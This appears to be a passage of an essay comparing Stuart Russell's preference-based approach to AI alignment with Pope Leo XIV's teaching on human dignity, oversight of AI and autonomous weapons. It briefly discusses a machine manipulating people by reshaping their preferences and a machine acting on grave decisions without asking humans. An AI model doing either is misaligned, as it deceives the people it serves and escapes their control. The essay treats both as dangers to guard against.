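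In his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV contrasts the Tower of Babel with Nehemiah's rebuilding of Jerusalem, in which each family took a section of the wall. Part of what he calls the "Babel syndrome" is the belief that one common language, perhaps a digital one, could turn everything into data, even what is mysterious about a person. A utility function, a formula that turns everything someone cares about into one number, is a good example of what he means, though he doesn't mention utility functions there.

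The difference shows up when people's interests conflict. Suppose a project is worth 1 to each of 99 people and −50 to one other person. The total is +49, so a machine that only added up preferences would go ahead. Leo XIV's standards include the dignity of each person and the preferential option for the poor, the principle that the needs of the poorest come first. Someone applying them would ask how the project affects the person who loses 50, and might reject it whatever the total. Russell treats whose preferences should count as unsettled, but a machine that serves many people needs some answer.

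Manipulation is also a harder problem for an approach based on preferences than for Catholic thought. A machine could satisfy people by changing what they want, and afterwards they might sincerely approve. Catholic thought can condemn this as an offence against dignity even if nobody complains. Russell condemns it too, and argued in the 2019 exchange that it is probably best to keep fixed-objective reinforcement learning out of systems that deal with people. But he needs a further principle to explain why people's earlier preferences should take priority over the new ones.

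Russell and the Catholic texts differ less than the word "preferences" suggests, since preferences in his sense can include a wish for justice, care for strangers or obedience to God. A machine that served a devout Catholic would learn to respect Catholic aims. It would also have to take some account of what a cruel person wants, because the idea of a preference doesn't exclude cruelty.

Some AI researchers have similar doubts on secular grounds. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture much of the content of human values, and that people may hold values that can't be compared on a single scale. They add that expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice, doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an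 assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards negotiate them. Like the Vatican, they want a standard other than preferences, but they would base it on agreement between people rather than on a God-given human nature.

Russell would probably reply to all such proposals that designers shouldn't impose values on machines. In the 2019 exchange Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. Russell answered that people do so all the time, and that there is "no hope" of "figuring out the right value function offline and putting it into the machine". To program a machine to protect dignity, someone would first have to define dignity, and a mistake in the definition would bring back the problem of the wrong fixed objective. Russell prefers a machine that stays uncertain about human values and is "minimally invasive",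 meaning it leaves alone any part of the world whose value is unclear. Such a machine would give some protection to things nobody had thought to list.

This is a good argument against writing a theory of the good into software, but Russell's own approach isn't neutral either. The decision to serve preferences is itself a value judgement, and designers must still decide whose preferences count and how to interpret people's mistakes. Leo XIV holds that technology is "never neutral" because it reflects the people who design it, pay for it, govern it and use it, and this applies to assistance games too. But he presents dignity and the common good mainly as standards for people to use in planning, assessing and directing technology, so Russell's objection to programming them into machines largely doesn't apply to his position.

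### Control in the address of October 2026

Among papal texts, a sentence in Leo XIV's address of 30 October 2026 comes closest to Russell's argument. He told the scientists, including Russell, that a reliable system that serves the human person is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences people cannot adequately foresee or control. He didn't rule out building the second kind. But the sentence goes further than the 2016 statement, which left loss of control out of its list of dangers, and his comparison doesn't depend on whether the machine has a will or when it might arrive.

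That sentence in Leo XIV's address sounds like Russell, and the scientists may have influenced it, but there is no evidence that they did. Leo thanked his guests for their concerns and proposals, and he gives no source for the sentence, although he cites his encyclical for many of the address's other points. However, a pope's advisers usually prepare such a text before the audience.

Leo XIV is stricter than Russell about human oversight of the gravest decisions. He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", in the English version quoted in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). In an assistance game, a machine that knows more than its user may do best by acting without asking. Leo XIV's rule would forbid this for these decisions, even where it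 gave better results.

Pope Leo is less alarmed about extinction than Russell, whose remarks for the October dialogue centred on the chance that everyone will die, though Leo told journalists in September that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*). Leo's address gave more attention to institutions, and Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) led with his call for international bodies that can put ethical principles into practice. He wants shared standards, independent oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. These would also matter for Russell's programme, given his doubts about enforcement.

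### Autonomous weapons

Russell and the popes both want to stop machines from deciding whom to kill, though for partly different reasons. Russell has stressed the scale of possible attacks, since autonomous weapons need no human operators and a small group could launch thousands at once. The film *Slaughterbots* dramatises this danger with swarms of small drones. Francis told the G7 leaders in 2024 that nobody should ever entrust a machine with the choice to take a human life. Leo XIV repeated this in October 2026 and added that a person on a list of suspects risks becoming a mere piece of data.

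The introduction to the academy's book opposes deploying lethal autonomous weapons without human supervision, given the technology of the time and the foreseeable future, and says that people must remain accountable. But the book doesn't call for a ban. One chapter presents the best-known argument for such weapons, that machines would judge more rationally than frightened or angry soldiers, and gives three replies: emotions can improve moral judgement, being killed by a machine violates human dignity, and military honour requires both sides to share the risk.

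Leo XIV's wording became stronger within a few weeks. In *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, Leo XIV (2026) warned on 24 September that autonomous weapons could endanger peace if states developed or used them without adequate safeguards and oversight. On 30 October he urged the states due to meet in Geneva for a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to take concrete steps towards a ban. Silverman reports that the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross had already urged states in August to use the conference to open the way to a binding treaty.

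An autonomous weapon can be dangerous even if it is quite unintelligent and does exactly what its owner wants. This makes it easier for Russell, the academy and the popes to support similar limits on weapons while disagreeing about superhuman machines and the control problem.
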